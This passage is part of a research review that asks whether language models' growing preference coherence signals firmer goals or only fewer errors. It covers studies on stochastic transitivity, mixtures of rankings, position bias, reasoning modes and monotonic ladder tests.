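Conversely, a person can have firm goals and intransitive preferences. Suppose a nurse is determined to move out of her parents' house by September. She works extra shifts for the deposit and views flats every weekend. She compares flats on price, size and commute, and prefers whichever of two is better on two of the three. From best to worst, the flats rank X, Y, Z on price; Y, Z, X on size; and Z, X, Y on commute. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A dealer could exploit these preferences, but they do not make her any less determined to move.

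These cases show that coherence is neither sufficient nor necessary for having goals. It could still be evidence of goals if things with goals usually have coherent preferences and things without goals usually don't. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the choices of humans and other animals proved transitive once the tests allowed for variation, so the nurse may be unusual among animals. But sorting programs, price-comparison sites and chess ratings also produce consistent rankings, and nobody credits them with goals. How much coherence counts as evidence of goals in a language model therefore depends on whether the model is more like an animal or more like this software, which is close to the original question.

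Wasson and colleagues make the same distinction for moral choices. They separate moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them in response to the relevant moral considerations. (Their "competence" differs from the competence reading, which concerns errors of any kind.) In their view, a model that weighs moral values must be able to rank them, so moral competence requires transitivity. They illustrate this with a model that chooses military targets and can give a respectable moral reason for each choice, even though the choices form a cycle. They add that transitivity does not establish moral competence, because a ranking may come from "a process devoid of moral content".

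### Consistency as a test without an answer key

The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) expresses this point mathematically in *Revealed Rationality*. He proposes to test and train language models with representation theorems, under which behaviour satisfies a set of axioms if and only if some objective accounts for it. The objective may be a set of probabilities, a utility function or both. These tests don't require anyone to label the right answers, because the axioms concern only how a model's answers relate to one another.

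The simplest test uses a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60%. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. Andrews uses the largest such guaranteed loss per dollar of stakes as a penalty. Here the penalty is 10 cents, because the model loses 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets. By the theorem, the penalty is zero exactly when the model's answers fit some set of probabilities.

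Another test applies a theorem by Sydney Afriat to budget choices like those Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5. A third, from Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a model's investments.

If a model's answers satisfy the axioms these tests check, no further test of the same answers can show that the model falls short of that standard of rationality. But passing shows only that the answers fit some objective, and they usually fit many. A forecaster who gives the desert a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day passes perfectly. Andrews stresses that coherence is "not enough", because a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and values.

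The proposal also bears on the two readings because a developer could use the penalties in training to reward a model for consistency without specifying what it should prefer. If coherence rose as a result, the training would have required the model to have a ranking, but not any particular one. The penalties would not show whether the model had come to care about its ranking.

Andrews also cites findings on forecasts that favour the competence reading. Paleka and colleagues found that models whose forecasts are more consistent with one another also forecast more accurately. Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for correct forecasts and found that its forecasts became more consistent, although the training did not target consistency. These findings concern beliefs, which can be checked against facts, and preferences may behave differently. But they do show that coherence can be a by-product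 of learning to give correct answers, which is the mechanism behind the judgment version.

Philosophers have long made a related complaint, reported in *Incoherent Values?*, that utility functions are easy to construct. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that any behaviour fits some utility function. A function fitted to a model's choices therefore needs to be tested on whether it predicts choices and conduct that were not used to fit it.

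### Which reading predicts which trend

The goal reading and both versions of the competence reading predict greater decisiveness, fewer cycles and better-fitting utilities. Imitation also predicts them wherever the training text is largely consistent. These were the first trends that Mazeika and colleagues reported, and they help least in deciding between the explanations.

The probe results are more informative. If models of every size had the same ranking, a probe should find it even in a small model whose choices reflect it poorly, but the probe largely failed in the smallest model. That counts against a fixed ranking and is consistent with either goals that develop with size or judgments that improve with it. The evidence is weak, though, because a small model's noisy choices are poor training data for a probe. Training the small model's probe on the large model's utilities could avoid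 this problem. If that probe worked, it would show that the small model contains the ranking after all.

A model needs arithmetic to value gambles consistently. If its utilities are again 2 for $100 and 0 for nothing, a 10% chance of $100 should have a utility of 0.2. A model that ignores the percentages and puts every gamble halfway between its outcomes would give it a utility of 1, however firmly it preferred money to nothing. Larger models are better at arithmetic, so the competence reading predicts the improvement without further assumptions. The goal reading can explain it only by assuming that the models also learned to calculate. When the prompt leaves out the probabilities, the model also needs knowledge of the world to estimate them.

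Mazeika and colleagues describe the expected-utility property as combining what an agent values with what it believes about the world, so an improvement can come from either. Andrews notes that their experiments do not test whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function jointly account for the choices, and he knows of no such test on a language model. A defender of the goal explanation could fairly reply that being able to calculate a gamble's average utility does not commit anyone to valuing the gamble at that average. But textbooks recommend that rule, and a model that answers "which is better?" as a textbook would will follow it.

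Instrumental values raise a similar problem. A model that values hard work in proportion to the chance of promotion has to know that hard work makes promotion more likely. Firmer goals would produce this pattern in a model that knows about the link, but better knowledge would also produce it in a model that judges each situation by its likely results.

All the explanations predict that a model's ranking will carry over to some extent to free-form answers, so these answers are weaker evidence for the goal reading than they appear. A model's answers in the two formats will match more often if it has one ranking and reports it more clearly in both, or if it makes the same judgment twice and makes it more reliably. "Which painting would you save?" and "Which of these two paintings would you prefer to save?" are nearly the same question, and the critic with the restaurant ranking would answer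 both consistently.

Firmer goals alone can't easily explain why different models' preferences converge. People with firm goals often want opposite things, so firmer goals wouldn't lead models from rival companies to agree. We would expect agreement if the models imitate shared text. We would also expect it if larger models make fewer errors of judgment, to the extent that the question has a commonly accepted answer, just as good students agree on a chemistry test.

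The fixed-ranking version can also explain convergence if the models already share a ranking. Suppose each model's utilities consist of the shared ranking plus its own distortions. If the distortions vary as much as the ranking does, the utilities of two models will correlate at 0.5. If the variance of the distortions falls to a tenth of that, the correlation rises to 0.91. Random slips would largely average out over 20 answers per pair, so the distortions would have to be lasting, as when a model regularly misreads an outcome.

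Changes in what the models prefer are the hardest part of the trend to explain by reduced noise alone. Mazeika and colleagues measured how closely each model's utilities tracked the power each outcome would give an AI. Less noise strengthens any existing correlation, so a faint dislike of coercive power in small models would look stronger in large ones. But the models' moderate liking for non-coercive power should then have grown too, and it stayed flat. The ranking itself therefore seems to change with capability. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, since developers have every reason to train assistants not to favour coercion by machines, and newer and larger models may have had more of that training. The change is compatible with firmer goals, but that explanation did not predict its direction.

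Competence is the simplest explanation for the gamble results, and imitation is the simplest explanation for the convergence and the changes in content. None of the listed trends requires firmer goals. This doesn't rule out firmer goals, because all the experiments relied on answers to questions about which outcome is better.

### Four analyses that could separate the explanations

Researchers can measure a model's coherence on factual comparisons in the same way as its coherence on preferences. *Multiple latent orderings* tests models on two factual tasks, comparing the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes, and two judgment tasks, choosing the funnier of two jokes and deciding whom a runaway car should hit. No one supposes that models have goals about half-lives, so if coherence on facts rises as steeply with model size as coherence on preferences, fewer errors would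 be enough to explain both. The comparison is fair only if the questions are about equally hard, and there is no agreed way to match the difficulty of comparing jokes to that of comparing half-lives.

The pattern of the remaining errors can also help show whether they are random slips around a single ranking. Such slips should produce choices that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, it chooses x over z at least as often as it makes the more one-sided of those two choices. In the table of evenly spaced utilities, for instance, the model met this condition by choosing the higher neighbour 76% of the time and the top outcome over the bottom one 92% of the time. If the last figure had been 60%, slips of equal size around one ranking could not have explained it.

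The condition "slips of equal size" matters because Mazeika and colleagues let every outcome have its own variance, and then a single ranking can break the rule. If z's score varies widely while those of x and y hardly vary, x can beat y almost every time but beat z only 60% of the time.

Wasson and colleagues use tests that distinguish errors around one ranking from a mixture of rankings. Their weak utility model requires that at least half of the choices on each pair follow a single ranking, and their high certainty model raises this to nine-tenths. A language model can go from meeting only the lower standard to meeting both without any change in its ranking. Their general random utility model lets a chooser draw one of many rankings for each choice, as a language model that imitates many authors might.

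Many recent models can either answer at once or write out their reasoning first. *Incoherent Values?* compares the two modes in the same model. Whatever goals the model acquired in training are the same in both, so a gain in coherence from reasoning points to better processing. This inference is not conclusive, because a defender of the goal reading could say that reasoning lets the model draw on goals it doesn't use when it answers at once.

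The last analysis measures the quality of a model's work instead of its choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* distinguishes between ranking an outcome highly and being motivated by it, and tests for motivation by promising a model an outcome if its essay or translation wins a competition. If the ranking reflects a goal, the model should do better work for an outcome it ranks near the top than for one near the bottom. The researchers also checked whether telling the model to try hard improves the work. Without that check, finding no effect from the promised outcomes could just mean that the model was already doing its best or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad.

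The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its simplest form.

| Analysis | Firmer goals | Fixed ranking, fewer errors | Better judgment, no ranking of its own | Closer imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual comparisons | Coherence on preferences rises more than coherence on equally hard facts | Both rise together | Both rise together, and equally hard questions get equally coherent answers | Coherence is high wherever the training text agrees, on facts and values alike |
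| Pattern of errors | Few errors, mainly between outcomes that matter about equally to the model | Random slips around one ranking, which is the same in small and large models | Errors gather where the better outcome is hard to work out | Systematic inconsistency where authors disagree |
| Added reasoning | Little change on simple comparisons | The same ranking, reported with fewer slips | Coherence rises, most of all on comparisons that take several steps | Coherence rises only if reasoning leads the model to settle on one voice |
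| Behaviour outside the choice task | The model works harder or gives something up for outcomes it ranks highly, and larger models do so more | Any such effect is about as strong in small models as in large ones | No effect, unless the task again asks which outcome is better | The model acts on a value where its training text or post-training contained examples of acting on it |

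## Whether the remaining inconsistencies are random errors

If larger models are more coherent only because they make fewer errors in reporting a fixed ranking, the inconsistencies left in any model's answers should look like random errors around that ranking. Three studies from 2026 suggest that many are not random.

### A stricter test than counting cycles

Slips of equal size around one ranking satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition introduced in the previous section. In symbols, whenever P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 0.5,

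P(x over z) ≥ max(P(x over y), P(y over z))

The invented model from the first section meets the condition because it chose the horse over the storage account 95% of the time, and the larger of its other two shares was 90%. If it had chosen the horse only 80% of the time, it would have fallen short by ten percentage points. Counting cycles would not reveal this inconsistency, because the model's majority choices would still form a ranking.

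Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young tested whether the remaining inconsistencies are random errors in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items on each of the four tasks mentioned earlier: city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes and runaway-car dilemmas. The people in the dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and under four wordings, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

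To find out how large a shortfall random slips would produce, the researchers gave each item a Borda count, its average share of wins against all the other items. They then fitted a non-decreasing curve to predict an item's probability of beating another from the gap between their counts, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. In the car dilemmas, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

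Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, because mixing them could produce such results artificially. The excess over random slips remained. For the six models with results on all four tasks, it averaged 2.7 percentage points on cities, 2.8 on jokes, 4.1 on isotopes and 5.9 on the car dilemmas.

Conflicting or half-formed goals cannot explain why a model gives inconsistent answers to factual questions, such as those about isotopes. The same kind of inconsistency in answers about values is therefore not, by itself, a sign of competing values.

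OLMo 3 7B, the smallest of the seven models, had the largest excess on all four tasks, as the competence reading would predict. Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest, fits this reading less well. It had almost no excess on cities (0.02 points) but 8.6 points on the car dilemmas, close to OLMo's 9.2, possibly because models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases or state that they are picking at random, and may do so more for some pairs than others.

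### Several rankings instead of one

Chawla and colleagues turn their comparison of a language model to a parliament into a mixture model. Every choice begins with a random draw of one ranking from a set of up to five. The language model then either tosses a fair coin or follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores of the ranking it drew:

P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)/(1 + e^−(βxₖ − βyₖ))]

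Here πₖ is the probability of drawing ranking k, αₖ is the probability of a coin toss under that ranking, and βxₖ and βyₖ are its scores for x and y. The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ). This equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if they split it 90 to 10.

| Effective number of rankings | Cities | Isotopes | Jokes | Car dilemmas |
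|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 2.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 4.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 2.81† |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 2.85 |

† The fitting procedure did not converge properly.

The value for people who answered the car dilemmas was 2.57. Their most common ranking, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives instead.

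On the factual tasks, the extra rankings come from persistent mistakes about particular items. Denver, for example, is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put it 41st, while two other rankings, which together carry 41% of the weight, put it third and almost level with New York. Qwen 2.5 14B's rankings had a similar problem with Louisville. These are errors of competence, but they are not independent of one another, as they would be under the simplest competence explanation.

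Chawla and colleagues rule out a single ranking only if the noise is independent and equally large for every item. If Denver's score alone varied widely, one ranking could produce much the same answers as several rankings that disagree about Denver. The researchers did not compare their mixture with a model that gives each item its own variance.

In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking with equal noise, with the largest gains on isotopes and car dilemmas. The gains were small or absent on cities and jokes, even though the fits for several models used about three or more effective rankings. The mixture also does not account for every violation. OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess on isotopes, 7.7 points, but the procedure found only one ranking there.

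Google's two Gemma models provide a small test of whether larger models make fewer errors around the same ranking. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had about two effective rankings and Gemma 4 31B had one, so the larger model looks more coherent. But the two models' overall rankings correlated at only 0.06, and the correlation would have been much higher if the larger model had only made fewer errors around a shared ranking. Gemma 4 is also a newer generation, so its training may explain the change better than its size does. On jokes, the number of effective rankings instead rose from one to about three.

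### Moral choices without sampling noise

Wasson and colleagues gave five widely used models pairs of descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. In one description, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, a woman sprays graffiti on the steps of a courthouse. Each act breaks one of seven moral principles, such as physical care, loyalty or respect for authority. The researchers used six groups of seven descriptions, from the most to the least severe, with 21 pairs in each group. They presented each group in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

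They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models, before any written reasoning, so chance variation between attempts cannot explain the results. They applied the three standards described earlier. The first requires at least half of the choices on every pair to follow one ranking, the second requires at least nine-tenths to do so, and the third requires a mixture of rankings to reproduce the probabilities.

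| Sets that met each standard | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

In the 24 sets that failed the weakest standard, the majority choices contained at least one cycle. Random slips cannot produce such a cycle, because if a model follows its ranking more often than not on every pair, its majority choices will always match that ranking. Random error around one ranking therefore cannot fully explain the choices in at least 40% of the sets.

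The mixture test is strict in a different way. It asks whether some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven principles reproduces all 21 probabilities. Any mixture must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

because each ranking in it that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 pass, although the majority choices form a cycle. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92 fail, since they give 1.06, although the model follows one ranking more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 both had sets that met the 90% standard and failed the mixture test, so a failure can reflect a small irregularity in otherwise orderly choices.

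The 24 sets with cycles are stronger evidence against the mixture explanation. Chawla and colleagues proposed mixtures to explain how consistent rankings could combine into cycles, but Wasson and colleagues' detailed results show that none of these 24 sets fit a mixture either.

### Why the studies disagree about mixtures

The disagreement is less direct than it looks. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predict choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings fits the choices exactly. Choices that exactly followed Chawla and colleagues' mixture model would pass the second test, because Bradley–Terry choices, coin tosses and any combination of the two can be written as mixtures of rankings. But several rankings can predict choices better than one and still not describe the language model accurately.

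The studies also treat wording and order differently. Chawla and colleagues held these fixed when they tested for random slips, but pooled all eight combinations when they fitted the mixtures. If a model followed one ranking under one wording and another under a second, the pooled answers would be a mixture of two rankings, even though the model never chose between them at random. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. Several of the models Chawla and colleagues tested wrote out their reasoning before answering, which may have led them to settle on different considerations in different attempts.

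The result of an exact test depends on how large a mismatch counts as a failure, and Wasson and colleagues leave that number blank in their preprint. The evidence against purely random errors is therefore stronger than the evidence for or against each model having several distinct rankings.

### How averaging can create a ranking

Reversing the order of the two descriptions should not change which one a model judges worse. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, reversing the order changed the ranking or its violations in 26 of 30 cases (five models with six groups each). GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six groups.

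Grok's choices in the most severe group show that testing only one order can be misleading. In the original order, its choices fit a ranking with violations of liberty and physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. In the other order, they fit almost the exact reverse ranking. Grok still chose one option with at least 90% probability on every pair, and its choices met all three standards. A habit of choosing by position would produce this result if the pairs always listed the principles in the same sequence, because the choices would be decisive and perfectly transitive without reflecting any moral judgment.

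Wasson and colleagues next averaged each model's 12 sets into one. After averaging, four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four ranked harm to physical care as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 separate sets had. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact. Their detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking in both orders of the fourth group, although the researchers say the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets.

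The following invented probabilities show how two cycles can average to a ranking.

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | Cycle in the opposite direction |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.575 | x, then y, then z |

The average also passes the mixture test, since 0.60 + 0.60 − 0.575 is 0.625. If every set fits a mixture, their average must too, and the average can fit one even when the individual sets don't. Averaging can also create a fit to a single ranking, but it can remove one as well, because two sets with different rankings can average to a cycle.

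This is a problem for Mazeika and colleagues, who average over both orders before they fit utilities or count cycles. They take an "A" in both orders as a sign of indifference, and they note that averaging improves the fit. They also found that each model tends to favour one letter. On pairs without a clear preference, GPT-4o often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

The better fit is weaker evidence than they suggest, because averaging can produce order that neither set of answers has. But averaging two presentations of the same question is easier to justify than averaging six groups of different wrongdoings. If a model's bias towards one letter is about equally strong on every pair, swapping the options cancels it and leaves the model's own ranking. Grok's reversal is another good reason to swap them, since a researcher who used only one order would have mistaken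 a habit of choosing by position for firm moral priorities.

The indifference explanation requires that reversals happen mainly between outcomes the model values about equally. That could be true of the moral choices, because the descriptions in each group were close in severity, though human ratings still differed by up to about one point on a five-point scale. Researchers could test this by fitting utilities to the answers in one order and checking whether the answers in the other order differ only where those utilities are close. The cycle rates below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues report for the largest models are for preferences averaged over both orders, so the rate within either order could be higher.

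### Transitive choices that depend on the menu

A model's investment choices can be almost perfectly transitive and still depend on things that should not matter. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Every model consistently favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Eleven models had transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, although the paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score.

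The researchers then offered each model the same portfolio as both option A and option B. Scores ranged from 0 for a model that always picked the same letter to 1 for a model that gave each letter a probability of one half. Eight of the 12 models scored below 0.08, including Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which all scored 0.000. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.836.

Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. In the example above, this could be a return of 4% with a standard deviation of 25%. Nobody should want it, and its presence should not change the odds of choosing A over B. The score is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the logarithm of those odds. Scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15.

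These failures rarely show up as cycles, because transitivity depends only on which option the model favours, and a worthless third option can weaken a strong preference for A over B without reversing it. Buchanan and Foster also calculated transitivity after averaging out the effect of position, so their near-perfect scores do not measure how transitive the choices are when the options appear in only one order.

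Their findings support Mazeika and colleagues on one point. They report that position bias decides the choice only when the portfolios are identical or nearly identical, where it costs the investor little. This suggests that position matters little in choices with clear numbers and more in moral choices, where the options may be closer in value. They also suggest that models more sensitive to position are more sensitive to irrelevant options, but in their table the two scores correlate at only about 0.24 across the 12 models.

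The scores also favour models that respond weakly to everything. One extra unit of utility, equivalent to a percentage point of return, raised Gemma 4 31B's log odds by 1.48 and those of Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.039. If a model's odds hardly change when the returns change, they probably won't change much when an irrelevant option appears. Llama's better scores may therefore reflect indecision as much as good judgment, and greater decisiveness may amplify a model's biases along with its preferences.

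However, training can make a model of fixed size more decisive without giving it a strong bias towards one position. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each towards a different attitude to risk. Both copies became much more responsive to returns, and their scores on identical portfolios rose above 0.98. When the worthless third option appeared, one copy did slightly better than the original and the other did worse.

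### Comparing facts and values at equal difficulty

None of these results shows how much of the trend with model size comes from fewer errors. Measuring that would require the comparison between factual and value questions proposed in the previous section, with both kinds of question equally difficult. Chawla and colleagues came closest by giving the same models both kinds of task, but they did not match the tasks for difficulty. Their seven models also come from five developers and differ in training as well as size.

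A better comparison would use models from one family that differ in size but were trained as similarly as possible. Researchers would choose sets of three factual items and sets of three value-laden outcomes on which the smallest model produces cycles equally often. They would then collect fresh answers, because sets chosen on noisy answers can look better matched than they are. They would give every model the same prompt format, present the options in both orders, and count cycles within each order before averaging. As a further check on difficulty, they could measure how often people change their answers when asked the same questions twice.

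These cycle rates are invented. The factual column is the same in both cases, and the other two columns show different possible results for the value questions.

| Parameters | Factual questions | Value questions, same fall | Value questions, steeper fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 billion | 12% | 13% | 7% |
| 70 billion | 6% | 6% | 1% |

If cycles on value questions fell from 20% to 6%, as they do on factual questions, competence alone could explain the trend. The largest model might still have goals, but its greater coherence would not be evidence of them.

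If cycles on value questions fell to 1%, a general reduction in errors would not be enough to explain it. By the earlier formula, in which a slip rate of e gives a cycle rate of e(1 − e), the largest model would slip on about 6.4% of factual comparisons and 1.0% of value comparisons. These estimates are rough because real errors are not all independent slips, but the gap in cycle rates does not depend on the formula and would be easy to detect. With 1,000 independent sets of three, the standard errors would be about 0.8 percentage points for the factual cycle rate and 0.3 for the value cycle rate. They would be larger if the sets shared many pairs.

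The extra five points could come from firmer goals, from post-training that taught the larger models fixed answers to moral questions, or from training text that is more consistent about values than about the chosen facts. Running the comparison on base models as well would help rule out post-training.

Cycles on value questions could also fall more slowly than cycles on factual ones. Qwen 3.6 35B, which made near-perfect choices about cities but erratic ones about accidents, shows that a model can be far more consistent about easy facts than about values. If the same gap appeared between equally difficult questions and widened with model size, models' ability to compare options would be improving faster than their preferences were settling. That would be stronger evidence against the view that coherence reflects goals than an equal fall in both kinds of cycles.

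## How reasoning, task difficulty and training stage change coherence

Reasoning before answering doesn't change a model's weights (its trained parameters), so any coherence it adds can't come from firmer goals acquired in training. *Incoherent Values?*, by Elena Ajavi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar, compares models with and without reasoning on a new, harder test of coherence.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

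Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, Ajavi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by varying a single feature. In one of these seven-step ladders, step 4 is the original outcome, in which a human is happy for ten minutes. At step 1 the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and at step 7 they feel more intense happiness than ever before.

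The researchers kept 100 ladders and compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, asking about each pair ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step. This makes 3,000 curves for each of the 16 configurations, where a configuration is a model with reasoning switched either on or off. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next.

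Suppose a model chooses the ladder outcome in 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 of 20 trials at successive steps up a ladder. The win rate drops from 0.50 at step 4 to 0.45 at step 5, so the curve fails because of a single answer. A dip can also reveal a preference cycle. If the model chose the ladder outcome 12 times at step 4 and 8 times at step 5, it would prefer step 4 to the comparison outcome and the comparison outcome to step 5, even though it prefers step 5 to step 4 when asked directly.

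Real curves contain such dips. Slides by Ajavi and colleagues show them for GLM-4.5 hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When it chose between the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death, the win rate for happiness fell between steps 3 and 4 and again between steps 6 and 7.

On average, 59.5% of curves passed across all 16 configurations. But when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better step 97.3% of the time. The failures therefore seem to start when a model has to weigh different kinds of things against each other.

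*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) also varied the intensity of the stakes, testing eight models on six kinds of trade-off between scoring points and another objective. Choices depended significantly on intensity in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off. This is a weaker response to intensity than Ajavi and colleagues found, though the scenarios were very different.

### The same models with and without reasoning

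Six of the models ran in both modes. The table gives their strict monotonicity and the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend.

| | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Clear upward trend, off | Clear upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
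| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than the standard model without it. In the other three families, the changes were +4.1, +2.1 and −8.8 points, so the large gains may be limited to GPT-5.4. The prompts also differed slightly between the modes with and without reasoning. In reasoning mode, the GPT-5.4 models could produce at most 150 to 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other models. If that limit covered hidden reasoning as well as the answer, the largest gains came from only a paragraph or two of reasoning.

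Within the GPT-5.4 family, the score does not rise steadily with size, as Mini scores higher than the standard model both with and without reasoning. Ministral 3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, scores 58.2% without reasoning, almost the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajavi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from scale. They conjecture, but did not test, that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent.

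On the direct comparisons between steps, however, accuracy rises with model size. Without reasoning, it is 95.8% for Nano, 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for the standard model, and the order is the same with reasoning. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found, and that Wang and colleagues found again on other questions, may therefore hold for only some kinds of comparison, though three models from one family are a small sample.

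### Does reasoning create coherence or reveal it?

Ajavi and colleagues suggest that reasoning directs a model's attention to an evaluative structure it already has, rather than creating values, much as a person may need a moment to recall what matters to them. Someone who thinks coherence reflects goals can accept this and say that reasoning lets the model consult its goals.

If this reply is right, models can still have goals, but rising coherence is not evidence that those goals are firmer. If Nano holds the same values at 25.3% as at 58.2%, then a 33-point gap can come entirely from how well a model applies its values. A gap of that size between a small model and a large one could have the same cause.

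Reasoning also improves consistency on questions that involve no values. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models which of two entities scored higher on some numerical attribute, and checked whether the answers agreed with the numbers the models gave when asked for them separately. With reasoning on, Alibaba's Qwen3 models were more accurate and more consistent with their own numbers. Some inconsistency remained, even though the task only requires recalling two numbers and comparing them. In many of the reasoning texts the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

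So reasoning can make preferences more coherent even if a model has no goals. The gain in coherence also does not prove that the model weighed the options as its reasoning describes, so the gain alone does not show that reasoning "consults" values.

In one version of the competence reading, reasoning only removes slips around a fixed ranking, so Nano's rankings with and without reasoning should agree wherever the pooled answers are clear. In the other, reasoning helps Nano work out which outcome is better, so some clear preferences should reverse. The ladder data could be used to test this, because the same 21,000 pairs appear in both modes, but strict monotonicity only counts dips and doesn't show which preferences changed between modes.

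### Small dips and flat curves

Strict monotonicity is a demanding test, since one answer in 140 can make a curve fail. Ajavi and colleagues acknowledge this and also report less strict measures. The best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction explains 93% of the variation in win rates on average, and 77.2% of curves have a clear upward trend. Position on the ladder also helped to predict a model's choices on held-out pairs for 95.1% of ladder-model combinations. Models clearly respond to the feature that varies, even when their curves have dips.

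Random sampling probably explains few of those dips. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model should give nearly the same answer all ten times in one order. A dip usually means the model switched its choice in at least one of the two orders. The appendix describes a resampling check that would identify dips small enough to be noise, but the results tables omit it.

Flat curves are a more serious problem because they pass even when the model has no preference. A model that would save the alligator however happy the human was would produce seven win rates of 0, which is perfectly coherent, but a model that always answered "A" would produce seven win rates of 0.5 and also pass. The high accuracy on direct comparisons shows that models don't generally do this, but they still might on pairs where they have trouble choosing.

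Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the study and notably flat curves. Across the 16 configurations, strict monotonicity correlates at about −0.54 with the share of curves that clearly rise. Switching reasoning on lowered that share in all six models (see table). Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models giving a fixed answer about a comparison outcome and no longer responding to the ladder.

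Flat curves can't explain all of Nano's gain. With reasoning on, 23.2% of its curves had no clear upward trend. Even if all of those passed, another 35.0% must have both risen clearly and passed, compared with at most 25.3% without reasoning. For Mini and the standard model, the published figures leave open the possibility that flat curves account for the entire gain.

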